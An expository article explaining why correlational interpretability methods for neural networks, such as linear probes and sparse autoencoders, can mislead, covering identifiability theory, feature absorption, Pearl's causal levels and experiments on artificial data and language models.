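# How correlational analysis of neural networks fails: basic units, fragile concept readings, new data and causal tests

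## What correlational analysis of a neural network measures

An artificial neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose settings are learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer. A large language model, the kind of network behind chat assistants, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. Engineers can read every number exactly, but ordinary training doesn't specify what any of them means.

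Interpretability research tries to work out what a network's activations mean. Correlational analysis does this by observing the network as it runs, without changing anything in it. Researchers run the network on many texts, record the activations, and look for patterns that occur together with a concept, which is a property that people name, such as "harmful request" or "true statement". In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish two routes. Researchers can start from a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, or they can break the network into parts and then work out what each part does. The main correlational tool is the probe on the first route and the sparse autoencoder on the second.

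### From neurons to directions

Early work on image networks started with the single neuron, which is one number in the activation. This was in the spirit of the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience, which takes the individual nerve cell as the unit of the nervous system. Sharkey and colleagues recount that the approach ran into trouble because researchers kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated kinds of input, in both artificial networks and brains. Someone who names a polysemantic neuron after the first kind of input it responds to will misread it whenever it responds to another.

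The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network stores more features than its activations have numbers. (A feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it.) Suppose an activation has two numbers and the network stores three features, with A in the direction (1, 0), B in the direction (0, 1), and C between them in the direction (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron then fires for A and C, and the second for B and C. Each feature still has its own direction, although neither neuron has a single meaning. An activation with thousands of numbers has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another, so the overlap between any two can be small.

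Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition caused them. It cites a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Most correlational work also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of activations. Researchers measure the concept's strength by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the products. This reading can be wrong. In the toy case, an activation that contains only C gives a reading of 0.7 for A instead of 0. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version of the hypothesis,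 that some concepts have directions, but substantial evidence against the strong version, that all concepts do. They point to networks that compute with nonlinear transformations and features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a concept from activations. Take "harmful request" as the concept. The researcher gathers a set of prompts and labels each one harmful (1) or harmless (0). She runs them through the network and saves the activation at one chosen layer, often at the last token of the prompt. She puts some prompts aside for testing, and on the rest she fits a logistic regression:

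p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the activation, a list of *d* numbers, and *w* is the probe's direction, a list of *d* weights. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. The number *b* shifts the cut-off. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to between 0 and 1, so *p* serves as the estimated probability that the request is harmful. Fitting adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* agrees with the labels as closely as possible, and leaves the network's own settings unchanged.

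Researchers then test the probe on the prompts they set aside. Accuracy is the share of these prompts that land on the right side of the cut-off. Many studies instead report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, a probe with an excellent AUC can still misclassify many prompts if its cut-off is in the wrong place.

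If the probe does well, the concept is decodable from that layer. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, traces its main limitation to training the network and the probe separately. The network first learns its own task. It then only supplies activations for the probe, and the original task plays no further part. The probe's score depends on the probe, the labelled examples and the network, but not on how later layers use the activation. A low score is also ambiguous, since the concept may be absent or may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

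### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can only find a concept that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network, trained on the activations of the larger one, that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set. In the standard form, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out in full, an encoder and a decoder do this in turn:

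z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The activation *a* is again a list of *d* numbers. The encoder multiplies it by a table of learned weights, W_enc, and adds a list of learned offsets, b_enc. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero. The output, *z*, has *m* numbers, one for each latent, or unit of the autoencoder. Each latent has an activation value, which is its number in *z*, and a direction, which is its column in the decoder's table, W_dec. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its value, then sums these products and a fixed offset, b_dec, to get the rebuilt activation, *â*. The dictionary size, *m*, is larger than *d*, by factors of 2 to 16 in the survey by Barez and colleagues.

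Training lowers the following loss, averaged over a large number of activations:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the latents' values, weighted by λ. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse.

In the toy case, the activation (0.7, 0.7) could come from C alone at strength 1, or from A and B together at strength 0.7 each. Both explanations reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is 1 for the first and 1.4 for the second. Training therefore selects C, even if the network actually combined A and B.

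The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active at once. The loss penalises the sum of the latents' values instead, because small adjustments leave the count unchanged and so give training no gradient to follow. Some newer designs fix the count directly. A "top-k" autoencoder keeps only the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero, with *k* commonly between 32 and 150.

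The latents come without names. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the network, pick out the passages where the latent's value is highest, and summarise what those passages have in common. The summarising can be automated. Shu and colleagues show a latent that is strongly active in a passage about cooking starch and whose direction favours output words such as "food", "Foods" and "products". "Food" is a natural label for this latent, but the label is a second correlation on top of the first. It is based only on the passages with the highest values, and the latent may respond to other things at lower values. A sensible label therefore does not show that the latent is a feature of the network.

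### Three levels of causal claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to judge how much can be concluded from such patterns. The scheme sorts causal claims into the levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. Their running example is refusal, where a model declines to do what a prompt requests.

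An activation is associated with refusal if it helps to predict whether the model refuses, that is, if p(y | h) ≠ p(y), where *y* is the model's response and *h* is the activation or some part of it. This association supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier may cause both the activation and the refusal. For example, suppose an early layer detects violent vocabulary and this information travels by two paths, one that leaves a trace in the layer under study and another that causes the refusal. A probe on the layer under study would predict refusal well even though that layer contributes nothing to it.

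In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the network runs and observe the effect on the output. They may set part of the activation to zero (ablation), swap in the activation from another prompt (activation patching), or add a direction at a chosen strength (steering). They then compare p(y | do(h := h′)) with p(y), where "do" means that they replaced the value the network computed with h′. If the model refuses more often after the change, intervening at this layer affects refusal under the conditions of the test. Other paths to refusal may exist, and the effect may vanish on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

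A counterfactual concerns one particular run. For example, if a model complied with a harmful prompt, would it have refused the same prompt had the activation been different? On Pearl's account, answering this takes three steps: inferring from the recorded run whatever else determined the output, changing the activation, and recomputing with everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues hold that ordinary patching performs only the second step. This claim is the most debatable part of the scheme because a network, unlike a patient in a drug trial, can be rerun under the same conditions. It can process the same prompt again with the same random seed, and a patch on that rerun looks very close to a counterfactual. The paper lists the question of when patching and counterfactuals coincide as an open problem. The distinction between association and intervention does not depend on the answer.

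Fitting a probe or a sparse autoencoder gives correlational evidence, as does labelling latents by the texts that activate them most. The learned directions can later be used in an intervention, which gives stronger evidence.

| Method | What a good result supports | Level | Stronger claim that may follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Some direction in the activation predicts the concept | Association | The model encodes the concept |
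| Sparse autoencoder | A sparse set of directions rebuilds the activations | Association | These are the model's own features |
| Label from top texts | The label predicts when the latent is active | Association | The latent stands for that concept |
| Ablation, patching, steering | Changing this part changes the output on the tested prompts | Intervention | This is the mechanism |

To see how often published claims move into the right-hand column, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers containing 186 claims. For each claim, they recorded the level the method reaches and the level the wording suggests. They counted "correlates with" and "is decodable from" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "represents" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Of the 185 claims that received a score, 99 (53.5%) had wording at a higher level than their method: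 76 by one level and 23 by two. Those 23 claims must have combined associational methods with counterfactual wording, and they make up nearly two thirds of the 36 claims in the sample that rested on associational methods.

These figures are quite uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, extracted and scored the claims. People wrote the definitions, reviewed the worked examples, and set up fact-checks for 12 of the 50 papers. When seven models scored the same claims independently, their agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 threshold the study had set in advance. When Claude Opus 4.5 was rerun with a single fixed prompt, it found a gap in 41.9% of claims. The original figure falls to 47% without the cases that depend only on a definite article or a conventional verb.

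The paper's inconsistent treatment of "encodes" is a more awkward problem. The scoring rules place the word at the counterfactual level, but a checklist for authors at the end of the paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Anyone who follows the checklist will find fewer gaps, especially among the probing papers, where "encodes" is the typical verb. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how a reader could take the wording, not whether the findings are sound. Their result is a reason to check a paper's method before interpreting its choice of verbs.

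Whether a correlational finding is sound depends on four things. The first is whether its units are basic. Many sets of directions can fit the same activations about equally well, so another training run or dictionary size might divide them differently. The second is whether the reading of a concept stays the same when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. The third is whether the reading holds on data of a different kind from the data used in the fit. The fourth is whether the network uses the pattern at all, since activations can carry decodable information that has no effect on the output.

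## Why a good fit does not single out the right features

A sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations well has found one set of latents that fits them, but other sets might fit just as well. Likewise, directions other than the one a probe finds might predict the same labels. Whether these alternatives exist is partly a mathematical question. The proofs below all depend on assumptions, and most disagreement about the proofs is over whether real networks meet those assumptions.

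### Remixed coordinates

Consider an autoencoder with two latents, no ReLU and no sparsity penalty. Suppose *z₁* tracks colour and *z₂* tracks shape. Now let the encoder output the sum *u* = *z₁* + *z₂* and the difference *v* = *z₁* − *z₂* instead. A decoder that computes (*u* + *v*)/2 and (*u* − *v*)/2 gets the old latents back and rebuilds the activation exactly as before. This works for any invertible table of numbers *M*, because

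(W_dec M⁻¹)(M z) = W_dec z

The left side is the remixed autoencoder and the right side is the original. The two autoencoders have the same error on every input, even though *u* and *v* each mix colour with shape.

Statisticians encountered this problem decades before anyone studied it in neural networks. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of data. Their example of a model that fails this test is a simulated coin, which draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The share of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of tosses can distinguish μ = 1, σ = 1 from μ = 2, σ = 2. Classical factor analysis, which explains data as a mixture of hidden factors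 that follow bell curves, is not identifiable either, because rotating the factors changes their values but not the distribution of the data.

The hidden factors in a linear mixture can be identified, except for their order and scale, if they are independent, do not follow bell curves, and are as many as the observed variables. A sum of independent variables generally looks more like a bell curve than its parts do, so the combinations of the data that look least like a bell curve are the original factors. A sparse autoencoder resembles this case, since its decoder is linear and a latent that is usually zero is far from a bell curve. However, sparse autoencoders approximate an older statistical problem called dictionary learning. Hyvärinen et al. point out in the journal version of the same review that dictionary learning differs from this case because it has noise and more units than observed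 variables.

This guarantee does not hold when the mixing is nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), and in a fuller paper of 1999, that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions. The construction goes back to the statistician Georges Darmois in 1952. For example, each person's weight can be converted to a percentile among people of the same height. This percentile is independent of height, since at every height it is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Height and the percentile are therefore two independent factors that together determine the data. But weight, paired with the percentile of height among people of the same weight, works equally well. Requiring independence therefore does not single out either pair, or any of the countless others that come from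 transforming the variables first.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related theorem about representations in which each coordinate follows one factor of the data. If *z* consists of two or more independent factors and has a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions *f* for which *f*(*z*) has the same distribution as *z*, but every coordinate of *f*(*z*) depends on every factor. A generator that starts from *z* and one that starts from *f*(*z*) and first inverts *f* produce identical data. A method that uses only the data cannot distinguish the two generators, so the representation it learns must be entangled with respect to *z*, *f*(*z*) or both. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this holds even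 with infinite data.

The theorem covers arbitrary generators, but Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that a method with the right built-in assumptions could exploit. In their experiments, this did not happen reliably. They trained more than 12,000 models using six methods and seven image data sets. The random seed and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels.

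The two nonlinear results do not apply directly to a sparse autoencoder, because its decoder can only add up directions. But they do show that activations alone cannot reveal a network's features without an assumption about how the network encodes them. One such assumption is that features are linear directions that are used sparsely.

### What sparsity and extra data add

Sparsity excludes most remixings. In the colour-and-shape autoencoder, an input that activated only *z₁* activates both *u* and *v* after the remix. If the two original directions are perpendicular and all directions have length 1, the penalty on that input rises from 1 to about 1.41. (The fixed length matters. Without it, training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the values smaller.)

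*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) takes from classical sparse coding an exact condition for when a known set of directions gives each activation at most one sparse code. The condition uses the "spark" of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero with weights that are not all zero. If the spark is greater than 2*m*, an activation has at most one code with *m* or fewer active latents. If it had two, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2*m* directions equal to zero, which is impossible with a spark that large. In the previous section's toy case, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.7, 0.7) have a spark of 3. Codes with one active latent are therefore unique, but codes with up to two are not, because C can also be written as 0.7A + 0.7B.

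An autoencoder has to learn its directions, and it never reconstructs activations perfectly. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that in this case, for at least one dictionary, any continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on a share of the inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn identical directions but differ in which ones they mark as present in a given text.

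Their positive result concerns two autoencoders trained on the same data. The autoencoders nearly agree on both directions and codes, up to order and sign, under three conditions:

- The reconstruction error is low on practically every input.
- The directions active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular. Formally, ‖Dz‖² must lie between (1 − δ)‖z‖² and (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every code *z* that uses only those directions, where *D* is the table of directions and δ is a small number.
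- The latents occur in varied combinations and at varied strengths, and no two of them always occur together.

With everything else fixed, the remaining disagreement goes to zero as the error goes to zero. The theorem guarantees much less at the error levels of real autoencoders.

Better training can't remove the last condition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Data in which the features vary separately helps. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. The method provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale, but if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it recovers only a combination of the two.

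An extra observed variable can also make hidden factors identifiable. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) assumes that *n* hidden factors all depend on something observable, such as the time or a class label, and are independent once it is known. If this variable takes at least 2*n* + 1 values that shift the factors' distributions in sufficiently different ways, unlimited data identify each factor up to a rescaling of its own, even under nonlinear mixing. The paper concedes that this required variety is its one assumption that is neither weak nor natural. The other approach is to restrict the mixing, for example to maps that preserve angles, as in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022). Nobody has shown that language models encode concepts through such maps.

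### Sparsity rewards combinations

A unique answer can still be the wrong one. Suppose a network sees objects in three colours and three shapes, and represents each colour and each shape by its own direction. All six directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation for a red square is the "red" direction plus the "square" direction. An autoencoder can describe the nine kinds of object in two ways:

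| | Separate latents | Combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents needed | 6 (red, square, and so on) | 9 (red square, red circle, and so on) |
| Active per object | 2 | 1 |
| Values | 1 and 1 | √2 |
| Sparsity penalty | 2 | about 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The red-square activation has length √2, so a single latent of length 1 must take the value √2 to reconstruct it. The standard encoder can compute the combined code exactly. For the red-square latent, it adds the activation's "red" and "square" readings, multiplies the sum by √2, subtracts √2 and applies ReLU, which gives √2 for a red square and 0 for everything else. With room for nine latents, the combined code therefore has a lower loss, even though the network in this example built its activations from six parts. A top-k autoencoder restricted to one active latent would also need the combined code. With two allowed, both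 codes fit perfectly and have the same loss.

The argument also holds when the directions are not perpendicular. The length of a sum is never more than the sum of the lengths, so merging two latents that occur together never raises the penalty. Dictionary size does limit the effect, since four attributes with ten values each need 40 separate latents but 10,000 combined ones. Graded strength limits it too. If an object can be strongly red and faintly square, one combined direction no longer reconstructs it exactly, so merging increases the reconstruction error.

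Between the extremes, an autoencoder can mix the two codes. With seven latents, it can keep the six separate ones and add one for red squares, if those are the most common object. The loss is lowest if the "red" latent stays off whenever the object is a red square. Someone who inspected this latent would find it active on red circles and red triangles, name it "red", and miss that it is off for red squares. Researchers call this feature absorption. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) partly explains it with a proof that autoencoders fully recover features that are extremely sparse and do not overlap. In the example, every colour occurs with a shape, so the separate features overlap, while the combined ones never do. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that such recovery proofs rest on specific assumptions about the data. As a remedy, *MetaSAEs* (2026) proposes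 training a second, smaller autoencoder on the first one's directions and penalising directions that the second can rebuild from a few shared parts.

### Probes use whatever correlates

Labeling which training examples contain the concept doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the labels constrain the probe only on those examples. Suppose a network's activation is (*a*, 2*b*), where *a* is the concept, *b* is another attribute, and each is +1 or −1. The network therefore encodes *b* twice as strongly as *a*. If *a* and *b* are always equal in the training data, the only training activations are (1, 2) and (−1, −2).

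Many probes separate these two points. The usual choice is the one with the widest margin, meaning the largest distance between its boundary and the nearest example. Logistic regression also ends up there if it trains long enough on separable data. The widest margin comes from the direction that joins the two points, so the probe weights the two numbers 1 to 2, and its score is

1 · a + 2 · 2b = a + 4b

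On the training data, the score is +5 or −5 and always has the correct sign. On a new example with *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, the score is −3, so the probe wrongly classifies the concept as absent. Its accuracy is 100% on the training data and 0% on cases where *a* and *b* differ. Held-out data drawn from the same source would not expose the fault.

In this toy case, adding a few training examples that separate *a* from *b* would fix the probe. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this remedy doesn't work in general. Their proof favours the probe by assuming that the concept and the other attribute occupy separate coordinates of a fixed activation centred on zero, and that the concept's coordinates alone classify every training example correctly. The ideal probe uses only those coordinates. But if the other attribute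 also predicts the label on the examples nearest the ideal probe's boundary, a widest-margin probe will give that attribute some weight. This is because adding a little of the other attribute to the ideal probe moves the nearest examples away from the boundary, while the rest are far enough away for the change not to matter.

This can happen even when the training data include counterexamples. In an extended version of the example, the concept varies in strength, with positive training examples at (1, 2) and (4, −2) and negative ones at (−1, −2) and (−4, 2). The sign of the first number classifies every example correctly, while the second number, which represents the other attribute, has the wrong sign in half of them. Yet the widest-margin probe weights the two numbers 4 to 3, because this gives a margin of 2, compared with 1 for the first number alone. The probe then misclassifies a new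 example at (1, −2), where the concept is present but weak.

Kumar and colleagues were mainly interested in erasing concepts, for instance to stop a classifier from using gender. In null-space projection, a standard method, researchers delete the probe's direction from every activation, train a new probe and repeat. They prove that if the probe has picked up the classifier's legitimate features, the first deletion damages those features in a way later rounds cannot repair, and enough rounds can erase the activation altogether. In the original two-point example, a single round erases both training activations because they lie exactly along the deleted direction.

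They checked this on synthetic text and on three real tasks: inference between sentences, sentiment, and detecting mentions in tweets. The more strongly the concept correlated with the main label, the more useful information null-space projection removed, until the classifier was guessing. When they started from a classifier that did not use the concept, the procedure either made it use the concept or lowered its accuracy, whatever the correlation. These experiments test the damage from erasure and support the lemma about probes only indirectly, since they do not measure how much weight ordinary probes give to the wrong attribute.

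### More dimensions than examples

A probe can also fit labels that have nothing to do with the network. Suppose there are *n* activations with *d* numbers each, and someone assigns each a label *y* of +1 or −1 by any rule at all. The probe needs weights *w* and an offset *b* such that

w · aᵢ + b = yᵢ  for every example i

This is a system of *n* linear equations in *d* + 1 unknowns. If the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on) and *n* is at most *d* + 1, the equations are independent, so a solution exists for every choice of labels. In the plane, a line can separate three such points under all eight labellings. With four points at the corners of a square, no line can separate them under the two labellings that give one diagonal pair one label and the other pair the opposite label.

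Probing studies are often well within this limit. With 1,000 labelled examples and activations of 4,096 numbers, there are 1,000 equations and 4,097 unknowns, so a linear probe can reach 100% training accuracy even on labels chosen by coin toss. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the activations carry the concept. Evidence has to come from held-out examples, on which a probe trained on coin-toss labels would score about 50%, or from control tasks, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on deliberately meaningless labels.

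The same count shows how loosely the data determine the probe's direction. With 1,000 equations and 4,097 unknowns, 3,097 degrees of freedom remain, and every probe in that family gives identical scores on the training set. The fitting procedure selects one of them, typically by penalizing large weights. This penalty reduces overfitting in practice, because real activations tend to cluster and fitting arbitrary labels to them may require very large weights. But the penalty favors small weights regardless of whether the network uses the resulting direction.

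### The geometry each autoencoder assumes

The arguments about autoencoders so far rest on the assumption that a single latent could respond to the right concept if training found it. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that whether it can depends on the encoder. A latent's receptive field is the set of activations that turn it on. For ReLU, and for JumpReLU, a variant that sets values below a learned threshold to zero, this is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

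Suppose a network encodes "cold", "warm" and "hot" at strengths 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. A latent with a threshold can respond to "hot" alone, or to "warm" and "hot" together, but no threshold isolates "warm". A ReLU autoencoder can rebuild all three activations without having a latent for "warm". Top-k latents compete with one another, so their receptive fields are more flexible, but they separate concepts by angle. The number of active latents is also fixed, which suits only concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. But Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while truth seems to need one.

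Their experiments start with clusters of points in the plane, each standing for a concept. They score each latent by F1, which is 1 when the latent is active on all of a concept's examples and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a straight line can separate from the others, but never exceeded 0.5 on a cluster nearer the origin that no line can isolate. In a second test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. The top-k autoencoder explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* exceeded the cluster's dimension.

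To show that the encoder was at fault, Hindupur and colleagues built one with the missing properties, called SpaDE. It activates latents according to the activation's distance from a set of learned reference points, and lets the number of active latents vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the plane. It also had the most specialised latents on activations from the image model DINOv2, with perfect scores for a few of ten object classes, including "French horn" and "gas pump".

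The comparison favours SpaDE, since the artificial data have the properties it was designed for. All the tests also used concepts that exclude one another, whereas a sentence can be polite, false and about chemistry at once. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and present SpaDE as an example rather than the best design because it too assumes a geometry, in which concepts are separated by distance. The evidence is stronger for the general claim that autoencoders of different designs can find different concepts in the same activations, so a concept's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

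### How often the bad case occurs

Most of these proofs show that a failure is possible, and none shows how often it happens in trained networks. Nelson and colleagues' negative theorem needs only one dictionary with the bad property, and training may never produce it. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues allows any generator, including ones very unlike a language model. Kumar and colleagues' lemma depends on what the examples nearest the boundary look like. In the colour-and-shape example, the outcome depends on how many latents the dictionary has and how much the strengths vary. Only the separability count applies almost everywhere, and it directly concerns only training accuracy. Interventions alone do not settle which features are right either, because causal abstraction, which matches a network's parts to the steps of an algorithm by intervening on them, also has limits.

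Nelson and colleagues trained top-k autoencoders with different random seeds on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 40 latents active at a time. After they matched the latents of two runs, the paired directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical. The overlap between the sets of active latents was only 0.40, which corresponds to about 23 of the 40 in common. Allowing negative values raised the overlap to 0.63 but made the reconstruction slightly worse. Of the four designs they compared, the one with a more powerful encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest overlap, at 0.38. They attribute the low overlap to the difficulty of training this encoder, since it gave almost perfect agreement on artificial data.

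## Tests on artificial data, random networks and random labels

To find out how often autoencoders and probes fail in the ways the proofs allow, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. They can build activations from features they chose and check whether a method recovers those features. They can also run the method on a random network or on random labels, where there should be nothing to find.

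### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 features. Each feature was a random vector of length 1, and each activation was the sum of about 20 features at varying strengths. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on these activations: top-k, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which keeps the largest values across a batch of activations instead of within each one) and Matryoshka (which learns nested dictionaries). All four autoencoders' settings matched the data, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at once.

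They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖a − â‖²) / (average of ‖a − ā‖²)

Here *ā* is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The measure of recovery for each true feature is its highest cosine similarity with any latent's direction.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8. Top-k recovered 99.9%, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its strict limit on the number of latents for each activation. They then made some features far more common than others, as seems to be true in real models. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but top-k recovered only 43% of the features and the other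 three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

The uneven frequencies partly explain this. With these settings, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all occurrences, so an autoencoder can reconstruct a lot with those alone. They can't explain the first test, where every feature was equally common. There, the large dictionary makes a good fit easy. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35, which accounts for 12% of the activation's squared length. A second direction can remove a similar share of the remainder, and after twenty such steps only about a tenth would be left. An autoencoder picks all its latents at once, so it does worse, but it can still fit well without any correct directions.

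### New combinations of known concepts

An autoencoder has to learn a set of directions and work out which of them are present in each activation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests which task goes wrong when familiar concepts appear in new combinations.

They point out that a concept can be linearly encoded without being linearly recoverable. Suppose a network has a million concepts, with 100 active at once. They estimate that a nonlinear method could recover the active ones from activations of about 920 numbers, while a linear method would need about 20,000. A typical activation of 4,096 numbers would therefore be enough for the nonlinear method but not the linear one.

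A small example shows how a linear probe fails. Suppose a network represents "French" by (1, 0), "legal" by (0, 1) and "angry" by (−1, −1). The training data contain French legal texts, at (1, 1), and angry legal texts, at (−1, 0). For an activation (*x*, *y*), the widest-margin probe for "French" has the score

2x + y − 0.5

The probe's score is 2.5 for the French texts and −2.5 for the others. An angry French text is at (0, −1) and scores −1.5, so the probe classifies it as not French. This error is partly due to the training data, which contained no angry French texts. But if each concept had its own dimension, the same kind of probe would score the new text at exactly 0, so representing three concepts in only two dimensions changes the result from undecided to wrong.

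Someone who knows the three directions can avoid the error by solving for the sparsest explanation of the new activation. The activation (0, −1) is "French" plus "angry", each at strength 1. Because the three directions add up to zero, any other explanation with non-negative strengths adds the same amount to all three, which raises the sparsity penalty. This calculation uses only the directions and the activation, so it doesn't depend on which combinations occurred in training. A sparse autoencoder instead uses a fixed encoder that computes the code in one pass. Many encoders fit the two training activations equally well but give different codes for the third.

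Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared one-pass encoders with FISTA, an algorithm that starts from an empty code for each activation and adjusts it repeatedly until it settles. They tested both on combinations held out from training:

| Directions | How the code is computed | Recovery on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the autoencoder | One-pass encoder | Poor |
| Learned by the autoencoder | FISTA | Still poor |
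| True directions | FISTA | Nearly perfect |

The last row shows that the task can be solved. The second row shows that a better way of computing codes does not fix an autoencoder whose directions are wrong. These results suggest that the learned directions are the main cause of the earlier failures on new data, which the paper's introduction attributes to the one-pass encoder. An older method, which alternates between solving for the codes and updating the directions, learned better directions in small problems but also failed when the number of concepts was large.

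On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, FISTA with a learned dictionary outperformed top-k autoencoders on all eight data sets. These tests measured how well the codes predicted labels, so they don't show that the network itself uses the dictionary's directions.

### Concepts that occur together

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, used artificial text with two real language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each one for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They repeated some sentences more often than others to control how strongly two labels, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, were correlated.

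For each concept, Mueller and colleagues found the latent whose value correlated most closely with it, and averaged these correlations. Probes had the highest average by a wide margin until the correlation between the two concepts in the training data reached 0.9. The probes' scores were steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and fell after that. The scores of sparse shift autoencoders stayed level even at a correlation of 1. Mueller and colleagues say the theory predicts this, but the result is hard to reconcile with their remark that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without extra assumptions.

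Other measures of the autoencoders looked encouraging. Simple classifiers could recover every concept from the latents, and most latents were informative about only one concept. The main weakness was that each concept was spread over many latents, so a probe's accuracy generally levelled off only once it used about ten of them.

These results suggested that changing a concept's best latent would not affect the other concepts. To check, Mueller and colleagues set that latent to five times its highest training value and used probes on the network's final layer to measure the change in each concept's log-odds. They defined selectivity as the size of the effect on the intended concept divided by the total size of the effects on the others.

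| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Top-k | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Top-k | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the side effects added up to more than three times the intended effect. They were spread over seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" and "fantasy", so a typical side effect was a little under half the size of the intended one. Stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently make steering less selective, so correlated data cannot fully explain the side effects.

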